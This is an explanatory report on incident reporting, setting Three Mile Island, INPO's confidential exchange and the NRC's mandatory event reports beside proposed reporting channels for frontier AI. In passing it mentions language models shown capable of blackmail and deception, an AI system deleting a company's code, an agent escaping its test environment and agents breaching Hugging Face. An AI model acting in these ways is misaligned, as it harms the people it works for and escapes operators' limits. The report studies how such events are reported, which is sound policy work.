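# Confidential industry channels and mandatory government incident reporting for frontier AI

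## Why close calls need a reporting channel

When a complex technology fails or nearly fails, the company that runs it can warn other companies in confidence. It can also notify the government, usually because a law requires it. US nuclear plant operators have done both since 1979. They founded and fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, and use it to share accounts of faults and fixes privately. They also file public event reports with their government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started a private exchange, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring reports of serious events. How AI developers should divide their reports between the two channels is still unsettled.

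The nuclear arrangement grew out of one accident and an earlier close call that should have prevented it.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit. Operators used the water level in that tank to judge how much water the whole circuit held. As water and steam escaped through the valve, pressure fell and water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so its level gauge read high while the reactor was losing coolant. The operators trusted the gauge and shut off high pressure injection, the emergency system that was replacing the lost water.

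No serious harm followed. The plant was running at only 9 percent power, and a backup valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission), gives these details. Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, and the NRC both investigated the event, but neither told other plants what the operators should have done.

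Several people had worked out why a high reading in the pressurizer was no reason to stop the pumps. One was Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox and explained it in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978), an internal memo of February 9 copied to ten colleagues. At full power, Dunn wrote, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the same actions would have uncovered the reactor core and damaged the fuel. He proposed that operators be allowed to stop high pressure injection only if the low pressure pumps had spent ten minutes steadily delivering more water than the high pressure pumps could, or if pressure had returned to normal and the coolant was no hotter than normal.

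The Kemeny Commission found other warnings. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed the same misleading combination of rising level and falling pressure and sent his work to Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978. The company took nine months to answer and never passed the concern to its customers. An NRC inspector spent about five months in 1978 trying to get colleagues to take up the Davis-Besse operators' error, then bypassed them and met with two of the agency's commissioners a week before the accident.

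At 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, equipment failures at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, set off the same sequence. The relief valve opened as designed but failed to close. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut high pressure injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Coolant escaped for more than two hours before anyone realized there was a leak. The valve had also stuck open at this reactor a year earlier, and the utility had responded by installing an indicator light. But the light showed only that the control room had sent the signal to close the valve. On March 28 the operators looked at the light and concluded that the valve was shut.

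The metal casing failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. Very little radiation escaped, and the Commission expected either no extra cancer deaths or too few to detect, but it estimated the cost at $1 billion or more. It also concluded that the core would have survived despite the stuck valve if the operators had not interfered with the pumps.

The Commission thought Dunn's warning could have prevented the accident. That is plausible if the supplier had sent it as a direct instruction to change emergency procedures, but less so if it had gone out as an ordinary bulletin, given how Three Mile Island handled news from other plants. Analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports, routing them to the right person sometimes took months, and the training department then often left them for several months more. Operators got one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

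### What was missing

The regulator, the NRC, had a file on Davis-Besse. Plants already had to send it reports of important events, and the Kemeny Commission found that the agency held an enormous amount of such information but had no systematic method of searching it for danger signs. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticised the NRC for this in 1978. The NRC's published account of Davis-Besse listed the event as a valve malfunction and left out that operators had interrupted the cooling.

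The supplier also had duties. The NRC's *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980), sent to Babcock & Wilcox a year after the accident, cited a federal rule requiring companies to have procedures for evaluating safety deviations or informing the plants that bought the equipment. Despite this rule and the duty to report, the lesson did not reach the control room that needed it. The Commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety problems and sometimes studied them, but nobody carried them through to a fix, and the results did not reach those who most needed them.

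The Commission recommended that the government regulator look for patterns in abnormal events across all reactors, send plants clear summaries of the lessons, and impose substantial penalties on plants that failed to report new safety information. It recommended that the industry gather and analyse operating experience (what plants learn from their own and each other's events) from every nuclear plant, and build an international network to share the findings quickly. It also wanted the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, because meeting government rules does not by itself guarantee safety, and suggested that the newly created INPO could do this.

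Under *Task I.E*, the part of its post-accident action plan that dealt with operating experience, the NRC divided this work with the industry. The NRC set up an office in 1979 to analyse operating data, INPO took on the industry's own evaluations, and the two signed an agreement in 1981 to share results. A new rule on event reports followed in 1983. *Nuclear (Information) Power* (Lochbaum, 2016), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, describes the two efforts as parallel and commends both. It also observes that very few of the NRC's notices to plants describe a problem for the first time.

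### Hazard, near-miss and incident

Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island were the same kind of event at different stages. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) orders safety researchers' terms for these stages by how far a risk has turned into harm.

A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm, such as a valve that tends to stick beneath a gauge that misleads. Among Wei and Heim's AI examples, the demonstrations that language models are capable of blackmail and deception belong here. The capability exists, and nobody outside the test has suffered from it. (They add a step, the "situation", for the moment when the hazard meets the outside world, as when a company gives such a model access to its email.)

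A near-miss is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or happened to do no harm. The event at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant was a near-miss. An AI example would be a coding agent that issues a command to erase a company's code, which a permission check then blocks.

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or crossed a limit set by its operator or by law. Three Mile Island was an incident, and so was a case Wei and Heim cite in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The imagined near-miss differs from the code deletion only in the permission check.

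The line between a near miss and an incident depends on how harm is defined. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both near misses and harmful events. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), an entry in a database of lessons for chemical engineers, classes Three Mile Island as a near miss because it killed and injured nobody, though it gives the cost as $973 million. An AI agent that breaks out of its test environment and damages nothing raises the same difficulty. It has caused an incident on the definition above because it crossed its operator's limit, but a law that counts only deaths or property damage would not cover it. Each AI law draws its own line, and much of the argument about reporting is about where that line falls.

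### Why near-misses teach more, and where they stop teaching

Close calls are more common than accidents. According to the Kemeny Commission, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the Three Mile Island accident, and the company had not told its customers about any of these failures. Nine failures seen together are enough to show a pattern, but a single plant would have seen one or two and could reasonably have blamed a bad valve.

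A close call also leaves evidence that an accident can destroy. After Davis-Besse, the reactor was intact and the operators could describe what they had seen and why they had acted. Dunn had good enough plant data to identify the error and write a rule against it in under five months. Six months after the Three Mile Island accident, investigators still did not know the exact state of the core.

Near-misses end early, though, so they reveal little about the later stages of an accident. The overheated core at Three Mile Island produced enough hydrogen in the first ten hours to cause a burn or explosion inside the containment building, and the Commission found the people managing the accident unprepared for it. More events like Davis-Besse would not have taught them about this danger. Near-misses can also look like successes. A plant at 9 percent power withstood the error, and the danger became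 clear only when an analyst asked what would have happened at full power. A channel that collects near-misses therefore needs people who can ask that question, and enough time for them to do it, or its reports will give false reassurance.

### Why firms keep them quiet

A company can keep a near-miss secret, which it could not do with a wrecked reactor. It has four fairly ordinary reasons to say nothing.

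Companies have several reasons to keep close calls quiet. A written account of a known fault is useful to anyone who later sues over it, and a candid description of a failure tells competitors about the product and its weak points. The Kemeny Commission found that nuclear plant operators and suppliers often had a strong financial disincentive to evaluate and report problems that might bring stricter rules, partly because it was unclear which of them would pay for the improvements. Reports can also damage a company's reputation. Devanney argues in *A Little Background* that the owner of Davis-Besse did not want to publicise a near meltdown while the industry was calling meltdowns virtually inconceivable, and settled for a minor-looking change to its own procedures. This is one writer's reading of the owner's motives, but the incentive is plausible.

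AI companies describe the same fears. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit body through which large AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, share safety information in confidence. In May 2026 the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warned that sharing quickly loses its value if participants expect it to lead to regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The Forum's members would benefit from protection against all three, so the warning is partly a request for it. But it matches what a government-appointed commission found in another industry in 1979.

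Fear explains only part of the nuclear story. Most of what the Kemeny Commission documented was neglect, and it wrote that Dunn's warning "fell between the cracks". His memo was already confidential, so a promise of confidentiality would not have helped. It needed to reach someone outside the company, or at least someone inside whose job was to write to every plant with the same valve.

### Sharing and reporting

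The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes "information sharing" from "incident reporting", terms that people often use interchangeably, and its distinction fits the nuclear case well.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing the next event | Giving an authority oversight of safety |
| Direction | Several ways, among developers, researchers and governments | One way, from the company to a designated authority |
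| Timing | Continuing, with no triggering event needed | After a defined event, within a set period |
| Obligation | Usually voluntary, and dependent on trust | Usually a legal duty |

A developer that informally briefs an agency about a worrying test result is sharing information, even though the recipient is a government. In practice, this differs from incident reporting in what the recipient may do next. If an agency can fine a company based on its report, the company will write the report with its lawyers and think hard before sending one that isn't required. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and note that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. They suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems.

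The Forum holds that voluntary channels generally suit near-misses better than mandatory reporting does, and that a legal duty drawn too broadly would overwhelm regulators with minor reports and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. The NRC's experience before 1979 gives some support to the worry about too many reports, because the agency had more than it could make sense of. But the history also counts against relying on goodwill. Babcock & Wilcox could have written to its customers about any of the nine stuck valves, and it did not. A purely voluntary channel for AI near-misses would depend on developers being more forthcoming than Babcock & Wilcox was, under heavier competition.

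The question for frontier AI is who should receive reports of which events, and how those reports should be protected. Reports of a hazard found in testing, a near-miss inside a laboratory and an attack on an outside company may each need to go to a different recipient, or to more than one. An attack of this last kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protection could mean keeping a report from the public, competitors, the courts or the officials who impose fines, but any of them might have a good reason to read it.

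## INPO's confidential exchange between nuclear plants

Since December 1979, INPO has been responsible for warning every plant that might share a fault found at another, which nobody did with Dunn's memo. It is a non-profit corporation with about 375 staff, some on loan from power companies. Its 22 members include every organisation licensed to run or build a US commercial nuclear plant. They pay most of its $110 million budget, in proportion to the sites and reactors they own, and their chief executives sit on its board. These figures come from INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

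INPO keeps most of its documents confidential, so outsiders rarely see what it does. Its response to an electrical failure at Byron, a plant in Illinois, is a partial exception, because the plant's owner described that response to the NRC in slides that are public.

### A broken insulator at Byron

On January 30, 2012, a porcelain insulator broke in the yard where the Byron nuclear plant's second reactor takes power from the grid. The break cut one of the three conductors, or phases, that carry this power. In *Byron Station Single Phase Failure* (2012), the plant's owner, Exelon, explained why the automatic protection missed the fault. Relays measured the voltage between pairs of phases, and the plant would switch its safety equipment to the emergency diesel generators only if two relays both read low. Voltage dropped to about 59 percent of normal on two of the three pairs, but one of the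 two relays measured the third pair, which still read normal, so the diesels got no signal to start.

The reactor shut down, but its safety equipment stayed on the faulty supply until the operators disconnected it by hand. They took eight minutes to diagnose the problem, according to an NRC account that Kearney (2016) reposted. The NRC (2012) thought the faulty supply could have damaged the emergency core cooling system. It didn't, so Byron was a near-miss. Other plants needed to hear about it because all but one US reactor could suffer the same failure.

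Other plants heard about the Byron event quickly. On February 10, eleven days after it happened, an NRC employee mentioned in an email, *Operating Experience regarding Byron Loss-of-offsite-power event* (Feintuch, 2012), that INPO was also contacting plants. By March 22, INPO had briefed the industry in a webcast and used Exelon's input to write a Level 2 event report, its second-highest grade, setting out what other plants should do. It had also arranged an April workshop on possible fixes. Exelon had evaluated more than 30 designs and found no existing one that would solve the problem.

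Repairs took much longer than the warning. The NRC sent plants a notice on March 1, and in July it issued a bulletin giving the operators of 104 reactors 90 days to describe their electrical systems. In October 2013 the industry's chief nuclear officers, the executives in charge of each company's plants, committed every operator to a plan and schedule, as the NRC later acknowledged. In 2016 Roy Mathew and others filed a *2.206 Petition on Current Operating Nuclear Power Plants* (Mathew, 2016), asking the NRC to order immediate fixes or shut down the plants still running with the flaw. The NRC did not close the bulletin until March 2023, after reviewing and inspecting what the plants had done.

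Byron wasn't the first plant with this fault. Beaver Valley, in Pennsylvania, had lost a phase and filed a public report about it in January 2008. Staff there had checked the voltage as their procedure required and found nothing wrong. The NRC (2012) explained that in that type of transformer, the two working phases induce a voltage on the broken one, so the voltage on a lightly loaded line looks normal. Four years after the report, Byron still had no protection against an open phase, even though the industry had two channels for sharing operating experience.

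### How INPO grades events

Plants now submit events through the Industry Reporting and Information System (IRIS), a database that members share. INPO sets three deadlines by priority. For prompt reporting, the plant has six INPO business days from discovering the event to create a tentative record. For early reporting, it has 30 days from discovery, or ten days after the end of the month in which it discovered the event. For everything else, it has 90 days to send a complete and final record. INPO and other members can see tentative records, so members can start checking their own equipment before the first plant finishes its investigation.

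INPO staff screen each record, tag it and analyse its significance. If the lesson applies broadly, they may issue an INPO Event Report at one of four levels.

| Level | What it contains | What other plants must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommended actions after significant events, a critically important issue or a worsening trend | Evaluate the recommendations and act; compliance is mandatory |
| 2 | Recommended actions on a concern that applies widely and affects safety or reliability, even if no single event was significant | The same |
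| 3 | Notice of an important event and its lessons, without recommendations | Review, and act where appropriate |
| 4 | Analysis of a notable trend in equipment failures, human performance or another industry-wide issue, without recommendations | The same as Level 3 |

"Mandatory" recommendations still leave a plant some discretion. INPO requires "appropriate action" on each one, so a plant with different wiring from Byron's could presumably justify a different fix. But it can't file the report without acting on it, which is roughly what happened at Three Mile Island with news from other plants.

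INPO bases some reports on a pattern of events rather than a single one. In 2017 and 2018 it sent small teams to sites where fuel rods had recently failed. Each team had one of INPO's fuel specialists and two people from other plants. INPO reported the common causes to the industry in mid-2018, and in 2019 it issued a Level 2 report with a new standard for eliminating fuel failures caused by debris.

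The four levels replaced an older set of names that still appears in the literature. INPO's original programme was the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN). Its significant event reports described events and their causes. Its significant operating experience reports gave lessons from serious or repeated events and made recommendations that plants had to address.

In *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), the General Accounting Office (GAO) traced one of INPO's significant event reports. In June 1989, poor water drainage caused an electrical fault at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. A maintenance crew trying to clear the fault put a jumper cable in the wrong place and cut power to two pumps that circulate water through the reactor, and the operators had to shut the reactor down. INPO sent out its report on September 27. In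 December, NRC staff identified a need to alert the industry, and while drafting their notice they learned that INPO had already done so.

These reports describe what went wrong but are a poor guide to how often a part fails, so INPO built a separate database for that, the Equipment Performance Information Exchange (EPIX). A single plant sees too few failures of its emergency diesel generators to learn much from them. Lochbaum describes how researchers at Idaho National Laboratory pooled EPIX entries from 1998 to 2007 and found that when a diesel failed to start, the cause was usually in its instruments and control circuits. Plants also use EPIX data to estimate how likely their safety systems are to work in an accident. IRIS now holds equipment data alongside the event records, and members add operating figures every month so that they can compare their plants with others. INPO also collects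 reports of successful repairs and good practices, which Lochbaum considers an advantage over the NRC's notices.

### Checking that plants acted

INPO sends teams to check whether a plant's response to Level 1 and Level 2 recommendations has worked. Each plant gets a major visit about every two years. Full peer reviews, which follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators and usually involve 18 to 25 experts, alternate with smaller INPO visits. The visitors examine how the plant uses operating experience, as well as its maintenance, engineering, training and other areas. They also watch operators handle simulated emergencies. At the end they brief the company's chief executive. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 (best) to 5.

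After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether the oil industry should copy INPO. It reported that an INPO inspection at the time took five or six weeks, including two weeks studying the plant's data beforehand and two weeks on site. About a third of a typical 20-person team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not come from the company under review. INPO posted lessons useful to other plants on its private website, without naming the plant they came from.

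Peers run the same kind of equipment as the plant they visit, so they are hard to put off with excuses. They also take ideas back to their own plants. INPO expected to borrow about 650 peers for short assignments in 2025.

Since 2021 INPO has concentrated on weaker plants. It now sends a basic team of four on its smaller visits and adds more people if the plant's record calls for it. It expects strong performers to rely more on themselves. This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers, but it means INPO looks least closely at the plants that seem to be doing well and depends on its continuous monitoring to catch a decline between visits.

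### What makes a voluntary system bind

INPO has no legal authority, so it can't fine a plant or take away its licence. Its only formal sanctions are to take a complaint to the company's chief executive, then to the board, and finally to suspend the company's membership. Its influence comes mostly from what other people do with its findings.

The best-known example is a closed meeting at INPO's annual conference. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's president gathered the chief executives, then 26 of them, in a private room and revealed every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, another 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the larger dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1. One chief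 executive said the private session got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". The other companies might then lend that performer some of their staff.

Nuclear companies have a stake in how their neighbours run reactors, which Joseph Rees captured in the title of his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. The industry officials he described remembered that each utility behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island. The accident showed them that one badly run plant could ruin public confidence in all the others, and in Rees's account the companies organised against this threat from within, "unsafe nuclear utilities". The oil spill commission drew on Rees to argue that the oil industry's reputation, too, may depend on its worst members.

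Devanney puts more weight on money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, reactor owners share the cost of claims from a large accident at any one plant. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks Three Mile Island made the owners notice it.

Shared risk explains why the companies want their weakest member to improve, but that member could save money by not improving. Insurance gives it one reason to cooperate. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer for the industry, covers damage at the plant and the cost of lost power. According to the oil spill commission, NEIL charged plants with top INPO grades less than plants with poor ones. It also required operators to stay active in INPO or show how they would get equivalent oversight. No company had ever tried to replace INPO's oversight, and the commission expected that NEIL's board would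 quickly discuss ending the coverage of one that did. A suspension from INPO could therefore lead to a company losing its property insurance.

INPO's findings are confidential, but its members have authorised it to give copies of its evaluation reports to their insurer, NEIL. A bad review can therefore still have financial consequences for a plant, yet plants cooperate with INPO anyway.

The NRC's power to shut down plants backs INPO's efforts, as Peach Bottom showed. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at this Philadelphia Electric plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was unhappy with the company's response, so it scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent more letters. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a restart plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it,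 and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

The industry learned from Peach Bottom that INPO had clout, as the oil spill commission says, but at least three years passed between the first findings and the change of management, and the NRC, not INPO, closed the plant. That is hard to reconcile with Devanney's claim that operations would not deteriorate at all if the NRC disappeared tomorrow, because INPO would prevent it. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, told the oil spill commission in August 2010 that during its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they resolved particular safety problems. Even those companies, though, knew that a regulator could compel them.

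### Has it worked?

Ellis said that a typical US reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the 1980s, and that by 2010 the average reactor had no such shutdowns. Output had risen from 63 percent of the maximum possible to about 91 percent, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six. By then, some 13,000 people had taken part in peer reviews. INPO reports in its chapter of the NRC report that the industry's median capability factor, which measures how much of the time plants are able to produce power, was above 93 percent at the end of 2024.

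Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO traced much of the increase to a few systems, including the turbine generators, the main transformers and the systems that feed water to the reactor or steam generators. The industry wants to halve the number of consequential events from its 2021 level, but INPO says this "is proving to be challenging".

It is impossible to say how much of the long improvement was due to INPO. Every US operator joined, so there are no non-member plants for comparison. The NRC overhauled its own event reporting and analysis in the same years. Companies also had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. Even Devanney, who rates INPO far above the NRC, thinks that much of the rise in output during the 1980s came from demand catching up with an overbuilt industry. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear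 Energy Activist Toolkit #9*, points out that nobody can count the problems that shared experience prevented. He thinks the fall in shutdowns at least suggests that the industry's and the NRC's efforts both helped, which seems about right.

Narrower cases give somewhat better evidence. Between 1999 and 2003 the number of main generator failures that cut power production or prolonged an outage doubled, and unplanned shutdowns from generator problems rose from about two a year across the industry to about five. INPO and the industry began sending review teams in 2004 and stopped once performance improved. With numbers this small, some of the improvement could be chance, but the timing is consistent with the reviews having helped. In 2016 INPO resumed monitoring generators because reliability problems were increasing again. Lochbaum sees the same difficulty in both the industry's programme and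 the NRC's, where lessons that plants have acted on are often lost through staff changes and later modifications.

### The case against secrecy, and INPO's reply

Lochbaum could not cite any of INPO's operating experience reports, and joked that the industry guards them nearly as closely as nuclear launch codes. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an inspector funded by the industry can be impartial. Outsiders have no good way to test these criticisms, and the public would probably never find out if INPO gave a failing plant a generous grade.

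Secrecy can also hide a warning that the government thought important. GAO found about 12 cases in two years, including Brunswick, in which the NRC decided not to issue a public notice because INPO had already told the plants. The industry lost nothing by this, but the public did not learn that the NRC considered the problem relevant to other reactors. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

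INPO officials gave GAO several reasons for keeping their reports private. Plant staff would be less open with reviewers if their words might become public, and staff at other plants would hold back too. A company facing public criticism would become defensive and aim only to satisfy the rules, while INPO wants it to exceed them. INPO's reports also focus on shortcomings against a deliberately high standard, so publishing them could make a good plant look bad to the public. Publication would also push INPO into the role of a regulator.

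The argument about candour is persuasive for interviews and plant grades. An operator who admits to misreading a gauge takes a risk, and so does a manager who lets a competitor's engineers watch the crew make mistakes. The argument is weaker for the lessons INPO draws from events. INPO already removes plant names from some of these lessons before sharing them with members, and it could do the same for the public, although some plants would still be easy to identify. INPO's officials were also defending their own arrangement, and they gave GAO reasons for confidentiality but no evidence that disclosure had stopped anyone from speaking openly.

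GAO noted, however, that the basic facts of many events are public because plants have to report them to the NRC, and that INPO keeps only its evaluation and analysis private. Anyone could have read about Beaver Valley's lost phase in 2008, but outsiders still can't check from INPO's reports whether INPO warned Byron.

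## The NRC's mandatory event reports

Outsiders could read about Beaver Valley's lost phase because plants must report many kinds of events to the NRC, and the NRC publishes the reports. One federal rule, 10 CFR 50.72, requires a telephone call within hours. Another, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a written "licensee event report" within 60 days of discovering the event. The licensee is the company that holds the plant's operating licence. The NRC issued both rules in 1983, after Three Mile Island.

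### The telephone call

Many of the triggers depend on a plant's technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence, such as how many emergency pumps must be ready for use. The text in force in July 2026, in the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, sets three deadlines. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations.)

| Deadline | Events a plant must report by telephone |
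|---|---|
| One hour | A declared emergency; a departure from the technical specifications that the rules allow in an emergency |
| Four hours | The start of a shutdown that the technical specifications require; emergency cooling water entering the reactor's cooling circuit, or failing to when it should have; an unplanned trip of the system that shuts down a running reactor; a safety or environmental event that calls for a news release or a notice to another agency |
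| Eight hours | Serious damage to the plant's safety barriers; a condition that the plant's safety analysis does not cover and that significantly weakens safety; the start of certain other safety systems, such as the emergency diesels; a fault that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job; a contaminated person's transfer to hospital; a major loss of emergency monitoring or communications |

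During the event, the plant's operator must immediately report any worsening, the results of its own checks and any plant behaviour its staff do not understand. The NRC can also require the operator to keep the line open.

At a workshop for plant staff, Al Chaffee, who ran an NRC branch that assessed events, explained how the agency handled these calls (transcript in NRC, 1990). Plants used a red phone to call an operations centre staffed around the clock. The centre promptly told the NRC's regional office, which followed up with the plant. Headquarters had to decide quickly whether the agency needed to go into emergency mode and whether other plants might have the same problem.

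### The written report

The written report covers many of the same events. The eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires a plant to file one after completing a shutdown that its technical specifications require, or after operating in a way they prohibit. The plant must also report serious damage to its safety barriers, conditions outside its safety analysis that significantly weaken safety, and most unplanned starts of the listed safety systems. It must report any fault that could have prevented its equipment from shutting down the reactor, removing leftover heat, containing radioactive material or limiting an accident. Other reportable events include a single cause that disables two independent backups; fires, storms and toxic gas that actually threaten the plant; and radioactive releases that exceed 20 times the set concentration limits when averaged over an hour.

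Very few of these triggers require harm. A plant must report an incident such as leaving an emergency pump out of service for longer than its technical specifications allow, which crosses a legal limit even if nobody needed the pump. It must also report a near-miss, such as a wiring error that could have disabled its emergency cooling but that engineers found and fixed before anyone needed the cooling.

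US law has therefore required plants to report many near-misses for more than 40 years. This counts against the Frontier Model Forum's view that voluntary channels generally suit near-misses better. But each nuclear plant has written operating limits, a safety analysis and safety systems with defined functions, so its staff can usually tell when an event must be reported. A new industry may lack these.

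The rule also leaves out many smaller problems. A plant need not report one failed component as a lost safety function if a working backup in the same system could have performed that function. Expected wear is exempt from one reporting trigger, and a late equipment test is exempt if the equipment then passes. INPO's databases record many of these smaller failures. Edward Jordan, who ran the NRC's office for analysing operating data, told the NRC workshop that the event reports and the industry's component records formed a "continuous spectrum".

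A licensee event report must be clear to a reader who knows nuclear plants in general but not this one. Its required contents, according to the eCFR, include:

- the state of the plant beforehand, and a narrative with dates and approximate times
- the cause of each equipment failure or human error, if known, and how the plant discovered it
- the manufacturer and model of each part that failed
- the safety systems that started, whether automatically or by hand
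- the safety consequences, including which other equipment could have done the same job
- the corrective action planned, including steps to make a repeat less likely
- earlier similar events at the same plant that the company knows about
- the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions.

If human performance was a root cause of an event, the plant's report must discuss the causes and circumstances. This requirement would have mattered after the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, when the NRC's published account left out the operators' role. The rule applies at any power level, so it would have covered Davis-Besse, which was running at 9 percent power. It does not expressly require a plant to work out what the same error would have done at full power, which was Dunn's main contribution.

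### Byron under the two rules

In January 2012, an insulator broke at the Byron plant and its second reactor shut down. Under the current wording of the rules, the plant would have had to call the NRC about the shutdown within four hours. The loss of an electrical phase also threatened the equipment that cools the reactor after a shutdown, so the eight-hour trigger for faults that could have stopped a safety system from working probably applied too. One call can cover several triggers.

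Under the NRC's written-report rule, which has not been amended since 2007, Byron had 60 days, until March 30, to submit its report. The report had to describe the broken insulator and the lost conductor, and give the times, including the eight minutes the operators took to find the problem. It also had to explain which equipment was still available and how the plant would prevent a repeat. The information about the relays mattered most to other plants, because the relays compared voltages in a way that hid the fault.

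But the rule did not require Byron's operator to mention that Beaver Valley had the same fault four years earlier. A company has to list earlier similar events only at the same site, so it can comply fully without checking other plants, and someone else has to make the connection.

The written report is also too slow to serve as the first warning. The NRC and INPO had both alerted other plants to Byron's fault before the report was due. The report is valuable for its detail and because it creates a permanent public record. It commits only the plant that files it, so Byron's description of its repairs did not require other operators to change anything. To get them to act, the NRC had to issue a bulletin and INPO a Level 2 report.

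### How the NRC screens reports

According to Chernoff (2014), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Operating Experience Program*, the NRC disbanded the office it had set up in 1979 to analyse operating data in fiscal year 1999 and moved the office's work to other parts of the agency. The NRC started a better-defined programme in 2004, drawing on lessons from a second failure at Davis-Besse, where acid had eaten a cavity into the reactor vessel's steel lid.

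The NRC's *NRR Reactor Operating Experience Program* (2019), an internal instruction, describes how the agency screens event reports. A team called the Clearinghouse gathers the telephone notices and licensee event reports, along with inspection findings, foreign reports and documents from INPO. It meets regularly to sort them into two levels. Level 1 is for events that seem neither significant for safety nor likely to affect other plants, and the team usually emails a summary to specialists. Level 2 is for events that might be either, which get further evaluation, sometimes under a dedicated manager. An event serious enough for the NRC to send a special inspection team would normally be Level 2. If the facts are still unclear, the team puts the event in Level 1, marks it "continue to follow" and screens it again when, for example, the plant finishes its root cause analysis.

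Separate groups of specialists periodically look across many reports for common themes. Nobody did this for the nine stuck valves before Three Mile Island, each of which might have looked minor to a team sorting events one at a time.

To act on a lesson, the NRC can send plants an information notice, which needs no reply, or a bulletin like the one after Byron, which does. It can also change a rule or suggest that inspectors check for the problem on their regular visits. Chaffee told the workshop that in 1990 the agency typically issued 80 to 100 information notices a year.

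According to Chernoff, the telephone notices, licensee event reports, inspection findings and notices to plants were public, but the specialists' reports and staff briefings were not. Outsiders can therefore see what a plant reported and what the NRC told other plants, but much less of the NRC's reasoning. When the NRC sends no notice, they can't easily tell whether its staff judged the event unimportant or missed it.

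The programme that began in 2004 had been running for about three years when Beaver Valley's report arrived, but it did not pass the lesson on to Byron.

### Putting a number on a near-miss

The NRC's accident sequence precursor programme estimates how close a reported event came to damaging the reactor core, which makes it harder to dismiss events that did no damage. A precursor is an event that could have been an early step in a serious accident.

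After an event such as a loss of power from the grid, analysts estimate the conditional core damage probability. This is the chance that the core would have been damaged, given the event and any equipment that was broken or out of service at the time. The probability depends on what else would have had to go wrong to damage the core.

Suppose, with invented and simplified numbers, that a plant loses grid power while one of its two emergency diesel generators is under repair. The remaining diesel fails one time in 50, and if it fails, the crew has a one in ten chance of not restoring power in time. The conditional probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 500. If both diesels had been available and failed independently, it would have been 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 25,000. The two events could look identical from outside, with power restored and nobody hurt, but core damage was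 50 times more likely in the first.

Assuming that the two diesels fail independently is optimistic, because the same maintenance mistake could disable both. In that case, the second diesel adds little protection. This is a good reason to require plants to report any single cause that affects several backups, even when it does no harm.

Analysts use a slightly different calculation for a fault that lay hidden, because there may have been no event to start from. They take the yearly chance of core damage with the fault, subtract the usual yearly chance, and multiply the difference by the fraction of a year that the fault lasted. If a broken pump raises the chance from one in 100,000 a year to one in 10,000 and nobody notices for a month, the added risk is 0.00009 × 1/12, or about 7.5 in a million.

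Under the NRC's instruction, the Clearinghouse considers moving an event to Level 2 if either the conditional probability or the increase in probability reaches one in a million. The threshold is low because the programme is meant to find early steps towards an accident, and most events above it would still be very unlikely to end in one. The team can also move an event to Level 2 on judgement, without a probability estimate.

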